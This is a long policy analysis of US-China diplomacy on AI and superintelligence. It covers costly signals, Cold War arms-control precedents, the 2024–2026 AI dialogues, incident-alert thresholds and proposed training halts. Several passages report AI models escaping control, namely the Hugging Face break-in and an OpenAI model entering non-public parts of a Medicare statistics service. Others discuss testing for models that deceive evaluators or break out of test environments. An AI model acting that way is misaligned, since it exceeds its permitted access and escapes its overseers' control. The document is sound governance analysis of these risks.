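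That range can be very narrow, however. With these payoffs, the first stakes must be between about 0.67 and 2 if there is a one-in-three chance that the rival is defensive, but between 0.20 and 0.25 if the chance is one in ten. A government in a very hostile relationship would have to judge the size of its gesture almost exactly, without knowing what its rival stands to gain or lose. These ranges and the figures in the table are new calculations from Yoder and Haynes's payoffs.

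Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. Costly cooperation was more informative. Defensive players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest, and pairs of defensive players cooperated most often after a first round with medium stakes. But when trust started at one in three, these pairs still ended in conflict 60–80% of the time at medium stakes. Students playing for a dollar may not act as heads of government would, but they knew the rules and the exact odds, which governments do not.

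*The Price of Peace* (2020) used two survey experiments to study Americans' views of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. It found that the people most likely to change their beliefs after a costly signal were those who needed reassurance least. A Chinese gesture on AI might therefore persuade mainly the Americans who already favoured an agreement.

### Small steps that invite a reply

In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a procedure he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT. A government publicly announces a conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule and invites a reply, without making the step conditional on getting one. As the Belfer Center explains, the step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country, but large enough to convince the rival that something has changed. The government takes a bigger step if the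 rival answers with a comparable one, and reverses course if the rival exploits the opening.

President Kennedy tried something close to this in a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. He said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called it the greatest speech by an American president since Roosevelt. Ten days after the speech, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and on 25 July they and Britain agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground. According to Russia Matters, both sides then announced cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear material, and pulled back some troops in Central Europe, without negotiating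 these steps in detail.

The speech was only one cause of the treaty. Kennedy had already used the editor Norman Cousins as a private channel to Khrushchev, as The Nation's *JFK's Presidential Courage* recounts, and he used the speech to announce three-power talks that Khrushchev had agreed to host. The step also required little sacrifice, since the United States had finished a long series of atmospheric tests in November 1962 and both countries went on testing underground for decades. An exploitative government could have taken the same step, so by Kydd's standard it was weak evidence of American intentions. It probably did help two leaders who already wanted a treaty to get one quickly. China, then a year away from its first nuclear test, denounced the treaty as a fraud that would preserve the existing powers' monopoly.

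President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons turned out much worse. On 25 November 1969 he ordered the destruction of the American stockpile and limited research to defence, without asking for anything in return. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, until tens of thousands of people worked in it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, finally admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

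Soviet leaders may have seen Nixon's decision as a chance to get ahead, or they may not have believed it. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who emigrated in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were still working in secret. Moscow had no way to check, and Nixon had given up a weapon the United States hardly needed, because its nuclear arsenal already deterred a biological attack. It is also unclear whether his decision caused the Soviet expansion, since Soviet work on these weapons dated from the 1920s and genetic engineering had made it more promising. The main lesson for GRIT is about what to accept as a reply. Moscow gave up nothing by signing a treaty, and Washington could have asked it to open a laboratory instead.

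### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Some Chinese companies have similar ambitions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described human-level AI as his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence.

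The Chinese government's plans put more weight on using AI than on reaching superintelligence first. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for adoption of AI agents and devices across the economy to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Mazarr writes that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe the same emphasis. Chinese experts see the competition as gradual, think applying AI matters as much as having the strongest models, and do not expect to face a severe strategic disadvantage soon.

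China's government seems more likely to want AI mainly for economic growth than for superintelligence, but its promotion of factory software and cheap open models is weaker evidence of this than it looks. China has much less computing power than the United States, so a government that badly wanted superintelligence might also promote these products until it had more chips. If China obtained plenty of chips, a government interested mainly in growth would probably spread them across many firms, while one set on superintelligence would concentrate them in a few enormous training projects.

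Companies' statements can also mislead. According to Domsalla's summary, Jervis's 1976 book describes a common tendency to see other countries as more centralised and coordinated than they are. Americans may mistake Alibaba's ambitions for the Chinese government's, and Chinese officials may mistake an essay by the head of Anthropic for American policy.

### How each side reads the other's controls and proposals

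Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. American officials presented this as a narrow security measure, and supporters argue that chips sold for civilian use could easily end up strengthening China's armed forces. But a few weeks before the controls began, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. A Chinese analyst could easily see the controls as an attempt to keep China behind permanently.

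Even Chinese experts who want cooperation are wary of American talk about security. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects their views from around the time of the leaders' meeting in May 2026. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warns against using AI security to justify restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. She wants the two countries to share safety information, but says China would not accept a passive role under rules that America alone defines. She also describes what amounts to a spiral, in which each side's search for safety through a technological advantage may leave both less secure.

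American officials are equally suspicious of Chinese proposals for global rules. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Days later, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. That September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the United Nations that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. An American sceptic can point out that China would gain from rules that constrained the leading country, whatever China thought about safety.

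China's public statements may deserve to be taken more seriously. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel 2022) argues that a state can reassure others simply by keeping up a cooperative public line. Scholars usually dismiss such talk because it requires no sacrifice, but a state with hostile plans must make sacrifices to hide them. The argument may apply less to China, whose government can keep much of its policymaking secret.

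*Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* (Rust, 2026) explains that each government also has a complaint about the other's record. Beijing says Washington calls for guardrails and then provokes a confrontation, while Washington says Beijing abandons crisis channels to protest unrelated issues. In July 2024, for example, China suspended nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan.

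The two leaders' agreement in May 2026 to seek "strategic stability" did not settle this dispute. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, finds that Washington uses the phrase mostly to mean keeping competition manageable, while Beijing also means respect for its "core interests", above all Taiwan. Rust takes China's new acceptance of managed competition as a real change of position. Bishop (2026), in *US-China summit outcomes*, quotes a more distrustful analysis, in which both sides are stalling while they prepare for a long stalemate. Both governments could agree to the phrase without giving up much, so the agreement is weak evidence for either view. The difference in meaning could still lead one government to misread the other. If an arms sale to Taiwan led Beijing to ignore an American gesture on AI, Washington might conclude that China had never wanted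 restraint.

### Does knowing a rival's strength make a race safer?

Governments also misjudge how far ahead or behind a rival is. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find that whether better information makes a race less dangerous depends on the race. In their model, two countries compete to build a dangerous technology. Each starts with some research capability and chooses how much effort to put into safety, which slows it down. The winner uses the technology, and the less effort it put into safety, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that hurts both countries equally. Each country values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe victory by its rival at 1 minus the level of enmity, so bitter enemies see little difference between defeat and disaster.

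Cutting corners on safety is much more tempting when a small lead is likely to decide the race. In the model, a country's chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−md)), where d is its lead in performance and m measures how decisive that lead is. If two countries are equally capable, but one puts in the maximum safety effort and the other puts in half of that, the less careful country wins about 62% of the time when m is 1 and about 95% when m is 6.

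Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which both countries know each other's capability (openness) with races in which each knows only its own (secrecy). Under openness, countries that learn they are far apart compete less, because the leader has room to be careful and the follower has little hope of catching up, but countries that learn they are nearly level cut safety sharply. In a simulation with high enmity, openness was safer than secrecy when the model's parameter m was below 6, and less safe when m was above 6.

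Emery-Xu and colleagues take their historical examples from the missile and space races. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials thought they were far behind and built missiles in a hurry, but by 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Honest Soviet figures might have calmed them. The Soviet Union's open launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, by contrast, showed the Americans that the race was close, and they sped up. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to match their model's predictions, so the cases illustrate the model but do not test it.

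For AI, whether openness helps depends on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive, which is disputed. If Mazarr is right that it will come in many small steps, a slight lead matters little and openness should help. If the first country to automate AI research could leave the other behind within months, publishing the true gap might make things worse. The effect would also depend on what is published. America's lead looks wide in figures on computing power but narrow in comparisons of the best AI systems, and a narrow lead is more likely to make both sides hurry. The model also leaves out agreements. A government that wants to join one needs to show that it is holding back, and it may be able to do so without revealing how good its best system is.

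### First moves on AI

Most steps that Chinese experts suggest are modest. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and proposes technical exchanges on safety testing, joint or parallel exercises and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wants to extend the 2024 US-China understanding on human control of nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers and work out its details. These steps would give officials practice in working together, but they would reveal little about what either government wants, because an exploitative government could comfortably agree to all of them.

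The table sets out some first moves, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive. Either government could start.

| First move | Cost to the government that makes it | Reply that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Promise not to attack the other side's data centres | Little at first, but it gives up a threat it might want later | The same promise, with an exchange of lists of the sites covered, as India and Pakistan do for nuclear facilities |
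| Publish a full account of a case in which its own AI escaped control | Embarrassment, and some risk of helping attackers | An account of a comparable failure, detailed enough for foreign researchers to reproduce |
| Let the other side's experts watch safety tests on a leading model | Some exposure of secrets and capabilities | Equal access to tests on a comparable model |
| Stop the largest training projects for three months, with foreign observers present | For the United States, nearly half of a lead of about six and a half months if China carries on; for China, falling further behind | A halt of the same length, with equal access for observers |

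The three-month halt would reveal the most about intentions, because a government bent on dominance would hate to lose the time. It would also be easy to reverse. But Trump has ruled out slowing down, and the gesture could be too large for a government that barely trusts its rival. Publishing an account of an escape is a more realistic start, and the United States already has a suitable case in the Hugging Face break-in. Watching each other's tests is risky because it could show both sides that they are nearly level, so the tests would need to focus on whether people can control a model rather than on how capable it is.

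The government that makes the first concession should say publicly what response it hopes for and by when. Otherwise, its more hopeful officials may accept warm words or a new working group as a concession in return, while suspicious ones dismiss even a response that required real sacrifice. Silence would be harder to interpret, particularly if the two governments had since quarreled over Taiwan. Osgood advised varying the steps and continuing for a while without a response, which is a tolerable risk as long as each step is small.

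## Talks between the governments and what they can carry

A government can announce a concession in a speech, but it has to talk to its rival to agree on what would count as reciprocating. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024, then none for two years. Since the talks resumed in 2026, the two sides have agreed to keep talking and to warn each other about serious incidents.

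### What each kind of channel can settle

Only the leaders can decide to hold back on superintelligence, because only they can overrule the ministries and armed forces that want to go ahead. But a summit lasts a few days and also has to cover trade, Taiwan and wars elsewhere, so leaders can rarely settle more on AI than a principle or an instruction to their officials to work out the details.

Official dialogues can turn a principle into definitions and procedures. In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva and agreed on a design for a network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land to detect nuclear tests. Their agreement made it possible to negotiate a test ban, and talks opened that October. Within months, new American data suggested that the network would miss more small underground explosions than the scientists had thought, and the governments argued about inspections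 for years. The treaty of 1963 left out underground tests largely because they could not agree on inspections.

A hotline lets one government explain an event before the other assumes the worst and acts on it. Washington and Moscow set theirs up in 1963 because their messages had moved too slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet ambassador, quoted in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, recalled praying that the telegraph messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. Leaders later used the hotline during the Six-Day War. But a government can choose not to answer. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a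 call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

In unofficial meetings, which diplomats call Track II, academics and former officials can try out ideas that no government is ready to propose. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes five years of such meetings with Tsinghua University in neutral countries. According to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025), more than 30 experts from the two countries discussed how to rank AI risks at a round in Dubai in November 2025. They also compared what each side means by "loss of control" and rehearsed scenarios, including one about AI systems that behave inconsistently.

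Private groups can occasionally do more than talk. In 1986 an American environmental organisation and the Soviet Academy of Sciences arranged for American scientists to put seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site, which helped show that this kind of monitoring was possible. But private experts cannot commit a government. Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, argues that nothing can replace direct talks between governments, even if those talks are modest.

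### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The two governments issued no joint statement, and each published its own account. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", while the Chinese said they had objected sternly to American restrictions, as Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*.

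MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the discussion drifted towards politics and trade because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. This is probably too simple. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists China's science and technology ministry, industry ministry and internet regulator among the participants, although the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers that Beijing wanted the talks partly to steady the whole relationship, as it had used climate talks before.

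In August 2024 China announced a second round of talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024), but it did not take place under Biden. Instead, Biden and Xi met in Lima that November and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that China's official summary made the same point.

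Both governments therefore put the Lima promise in writing, which makes it harder for either to deny later. But it is not mutual restraint. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither government made its policy depend on the other's, and that the two negotiated only when and where to announce the promise. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this a good model for future understandings. The model works for nuclear launch decisions because neither leader wants to hand them to a machine, even without a promise from the other. A government that badly wants superintelligence would need some assurance that its rival would hold back before it did so itself.

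### The three summits of 2026

Trump left Beijing on 15 May saying that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails" for AI, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, beef and soybeans but does not mention AI. China's foreign ministry gave the first official confirmation on 19 May, saying that the leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Neither government announced a signed pact, and The Next Web reported at the time that nothing was signed, though some websites have since claimed that the two countries signed an AI safety pact.

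Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to start. On 20 September he met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, mostly to discuss trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contains a single sentence about AI. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said afterwards that Washington had proposed a system under which the two governments would notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

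The Washington summit produced nearly identical announcements from the two governments, except that they used different terms for the subject of the talks. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House also said the two leaders had agreed on the new term, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint. The difference is harmless for now, but it would cause trouble in an agreement to limit superintelligence as researchers define it.

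The two governments also disagree about where the Dialogue should lead. Beijing calls it an important pathway towards global rules centred on the United Nations (Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*), an approach Washington has rejected.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about their differences, as The Straits Times reported. China's public summary did not list those topics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

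The accounts differed most after the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times (2026), citing the official Xinhua agency, reported that Xi had called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The Global Times report did not mention military decisions. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the meeting.

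Bessent's account also contains two different promises. In the same interview he said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which is narrower than a promise about any military decision. Both navies have guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a person might react too slowly. The broader promise could forbid these guns, though the narrower one probably would not. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever a machine recommended. The Shenzhen understanding covers many more decisions than the Lima promise, but until Beijing confirms it in writing, it is weaker evidence of what China has accepted.

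### Who runs the Dialogue, and whether it has met

The governments did not say who would run the Dialogue when they announced it. Bessent and He, who have led the talks so far, are economic officials, whereas security officials and diplomats led the talks in Geneva. Bessent and He meet often and have their leaders' confidence, so they may get decisions faster. But they also handle tariffs and chips, so AI safety could easily become one more thing to trade for concessions, or talks on it could stall when trade negotiations do.

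It is unclear whether the Dialogue has held a session of its own. Both governments described a November session as the "next" exchange, so they apparently count the New York talks as the first. On 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen gathering opened, they had announced no separate date for the November session, according to EconoTimes. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the Dialogue, but news reports of the summit describe only the leaders' conversation and no separate session of experts. The governments may count the summit as the November exchange. If so, specialists have not yet done the technical work that only they can do.

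Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the trade truce, but not AI, as the business left for that meeting. The leaders could still usefully spend a few minutes there naming the people in charge of the Dialogue, setting its next date and putting the Shenzhen understanding in writing.

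### Should the talks be about safety or about slowing down?

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment, July 2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and the two would exchange information about threats and testing methods. Sheehan would probably want even an adversary to have a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. He thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now and would treat one as a bonus.

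Sheehan expects each side to learn from talks how well the other understands a risk, though he doesn't expect either to trust the other's promises. A long conversation, he says, often makes it obvious whether officials have thought seriously about a problem. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials likewise argue talks would give Washington a better view of China's advances and vulnerabilities.

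In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), written before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, urged American officials to brief the Chinese on the Hugging Face break-in and then ask directly whether China would consider ways to slow development. It argued that the two governments need only a shared sense of danger, and that the Communist Party has its own reason to worry, since an AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's rule.

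The think tank proposed five results for September:

- an emergency channel
- a definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down
- a regular working group on the subject
- a joint commitment to publish research on controlling AI
- a statement by both presidents about loss of control

The phrase "genuine security threat" came from a post by China's state broadcaster, which wanted the talks to separate such threats from ordinary technological competition. The broadcaster also said that Washington must first show that any rules bind American companies. The summit produced a promise of more talks and, at least on paper, the emergency channel, but neither government announced a definition or a working group on slowing down.

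Sheehan's approach is easier to start, but it can't produce mutual restraint by itself, because each country would act regardless of what the other did. The exchanges wouldn't remove the gain from cheating in a prisoner's dilemma, but they could help a great deal in an assurance game by showing each government that the other was also afraid. The direct question matters because Washington's refusal to slow down rests partly on a guess about the answer. Bessent said on 8 September that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Washington would lose little by asking, even though Beijing might well refuse, or say yes and not mean it.

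The two positions also differ on bargaining. Sheehan says the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials offer more safety work in return for chips, because a government that does the work reluctantly will do it badly. This is convincing for research, where outsiders can't easily tell real effort from a show of it, but less convincing for a limit on large training projects. A reluctant government can still shut down a data centre, and inspectors could check that it had. A ban on bargaining makes sense for the early exchanges, but it would make any later agreement on limits harder to reach.

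R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* takes a third position, supporting talks and crisis channels but opposing any enforceable limit, arguing that China would use one to catch up. It points out that the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks. The Soviet Union cheated on that convention, but this is a better argument against limits that nobody can check than against limits in general.

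### A sequence from alerts to limits

These proposals fit together fairly well if the governments take them in order, starting with the least demanding. Talks can go on for years without restraining anyone, so each step needs a result that an outsider could recognise.

| Step | What would show progress | What would show that talks have replaced restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Both governments publish the same list of reportable incidents, and one of them reports an embarrassing failure of its own AI | Officials praise the channel after one side has learned of a serious incident from the news |
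| Shared testing methods | Each side repeats the other's tests on its own models, and a bad result delays a release | Experts present methods they have already published, and no result ever affects a release |
| Limits | The governments agree on a test result that would make both stop, and on how to check that they have | Leaders point to the Dialogue as a reason why nobody needs to slow down |

The incident channel still has no public rules for when or how to use it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it. EconoTimes found in mid-November that public statements still did not specify what counted as reportable, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*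 that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Older agreements show that governments can agree on such thresholds. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a nuclear war. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires members to report nuclear accidents whose radiation could cross a border and endanger another country. China joined the following year.

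Two incidents at OpenAI show how much depends on the wording. One is the Hugging Face break-in, and the other happened in June 2026, when a model in an internal exercise entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Australia's Medicare system. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

| Possible threshold | Hugging Face break-in | Entry into the Medicare service |
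|---|---|---|
| The incident could threaten national security (the American proposal in September) | Unclear, because each government would judge for itself | Probably not |
| Harm could reach the other country (the approach taken after Chernobyl) | Arguably yes, since Chinese companies publish models on the platform | No |
| An AI system enters outside computers without permission | Yes | Yes |

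The last of these thresholds would work best at first, because an engineer could apply it without guessing at anyone's intentions. It would also produce some trivial alerts, so the governments could require an immediate warning only if the system had reached the other country or its developer could not stop it, and list the other cases in a monthly report.

An agreed threshold for warnings can also make silence stronger evidence of an attack. Suppose that Chinese officials find a program from an American laboratory inside a power company's network, and think that an accident and an attack are equally likely. Without a threshold, they might expect Washington to report 30% of accidents and to falsely report 20% of attacks as accidents. A warning would then lower their estimated chance of an attack from 50% to 40%, and silence would raise it to 53%. If a threshold led Washington to report 90%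 of accidents, and the rate of false warnings stayed the same, a warning would lower the estimate to 18% and silence would raise it to 89%.

These numbers are invented, but they show that a good threshold makes warnings more reassuring and missed warnings more dangerous. A government can't send a warning about an incident if the company responsible hasn't reported it. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the plan has no role for the private sector. Both governments would therefore have to make their AI companies report incidents within hours, and would need staff on duty who understood the reports.

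Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a permanent body that would write definitions, exchange routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The model is the regular talks on military safety at sea that the United States and China have held since 1998. China cancelled those talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed them in 2024. An AI channel would need a rule that alerts continue during political quarrels, when an accident is most likely to look like an attack.

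The two countries already share a list of concerns about what to test for. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 warns of models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, according to the Indian Express article *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. But the framework is only guidance, and Chinese rules give outside evaluators no continuing role in laboratories during development. The governments could sensibly start by exchanging tests for whether a model tries to escape or deceive, because these reveal less about how to build a stronger model than tests of hacking or weapons design do.

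Shared tests would also let the governments agree on limits before either was ready to accept one. They could define a "genuine security threat" as a particular test result, such as a model repeatedly escaping from an environment that both sides consider secure. Each could then say privately what it would do if its own system produced that result, and what it would need to see from the other. If officials still refused to discuss this after a year of successful exchanges, they would probably be using the talks to avoid the subject.

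Governments have used arms talks in this way before. From 1973 to 1989, NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated in Vienna over troop cuts in Central Europe. The Nixon administration wanted the talks partly to help it resist senators who proposed withdrawing American troops without matching Soviet cuts. The negotiators argued for years about how many troops the Warsaw Pact had and never reached an agreement. After Mikhail Gorbachev decided to cut Soviet forces, new talks produced a much more ambitious treaty in about twenty months.

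## Choosing what to limit and in what order

Any limit sets one rival back more than the other, so whether both will sign depends largely on what is limited. American and Soviet negotiators ran into this problem in 1970 when discussing missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. The United States had been testing such missiles since 1968, but the Soviet Union had not yet tested any. Washington proposed a ban on testing and deploying them, which would have left the Soviet Union without a proven design. Moscow proposed a ban on producing and deploying them that still allowed tests, so that it could catch up. Neither accepted the other's offer. Their 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads, and by the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was deploying multiple-warhead missiles of its own.

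Negotiators of an AI agreement would face a similar choice. The United States has far more computing power than China but only slightly better models. A cap on large training projects would take away an American advantage, while a ban on developing better chips would mostly hurt China, which still needs them.

### A halt run by Washington and Beijing

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the full text of a treaty. Governments would stop AI from becoming more capable until researchers had shown that they could control superintelligence, which might take decades. People could keep using existing models.

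The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other powerful countries might join later. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of a technical body that coordinated inspections and updated the rules. The head of that body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

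The main limits apply to training, in which a developer repeatedly adjusts a model's internal settings to improve its performance. Scher and colleagues measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
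| Other training with more than 10²² operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Unrestricted |
| Keeping computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips in one cluster | Allowed only at a declared and monitored site |

Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The owner of a small undeclared cluster therefore could not easily train a banned model. Governments would have 120 days to find all larger clusters and move them to declared sites. The owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work, such as running old models.

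Governments would also restrict research, which is the most controversial part of the draft. They would ban or closely monitor work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain free. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no way to avoid it. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold every year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computing needed 7.2-fold. Without limits on research, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model.

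They think such a ban is enforceable because few people can do this work, perhaps 5,000 at the top AI companies. American and Chinese officials would interview former AI researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Punishments for breaking the treaty would run from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its technological lead. China would lose its chance to overtake America. The ban on research would also stop China's chipmakers, which are behind, from improving, while Taiwan's could go on making the advanced chips they already know how to make. As a member, China could buy those chips with a presumption of approval, but it would need American consent to import the machines that make them. China has spent years trying to escape its dependence on foreign chips,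 so the chip rules could be the hardest part of the treaty for it to accept.

Leaving would be even harder. A government could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. A government leaving in order to race would probably not comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the precedent of North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

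They do not expect anyone to sign this treaty soon, so they sketch a route to it in six stages:

1. The two leaders promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and their governments start tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems and data centres, and notify each other before large training runs.
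3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to work on controlling superintelligence and on its political and economic effects.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

In late 2026 the two governments have part of the second stage, an incident channel, but they have announced no promise about cyberattacks.

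Some critics think a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could soon do the safety research themselves. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve the problem or may be untrustworthy, and that building more capable ones is the danger the halt is meant to prevent. They also say that leaders could end a long halt early if it proved unnecessary. But both council members would have to agree to end it, so either could prolong it for reasons unrelated to safety.

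Monitoring researchers and data centres could also help an authoritarian ruler. Scher and colleagues answer that the current race is worse, because as few as one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, people would live under surveillance for a long time before it prevented anything.

### Slowing down in the open

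*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, recommends a gentler course called Plan A. The project is a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In the story, voters worry about their jobs and about AI systems that design their own successors, and AI becomes the central issue of the 2028 American election. The two governments make their deal in 2029. From 2030 to 2035 they let AI improve only to about the level of the best human experts. They then pause until 2040 to work on safety before allowing superintelligence.

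According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the Plan A story assumes that America makes only good choices while other countries behave naturally and sometimes try to thwart it. The plan is meant as a minimum standard for judging politicians' proposals, so it is more useful for assessing whether a deal could work than for persuading a reluctant president to seek one. Timing also matters, because Trump's term ends in January 2029.

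Plan A has no equivalent of the Executive Council. Rodriguez and Cox explain in their summary that each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked the results. The agreement would start with the United States and China and eventually include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

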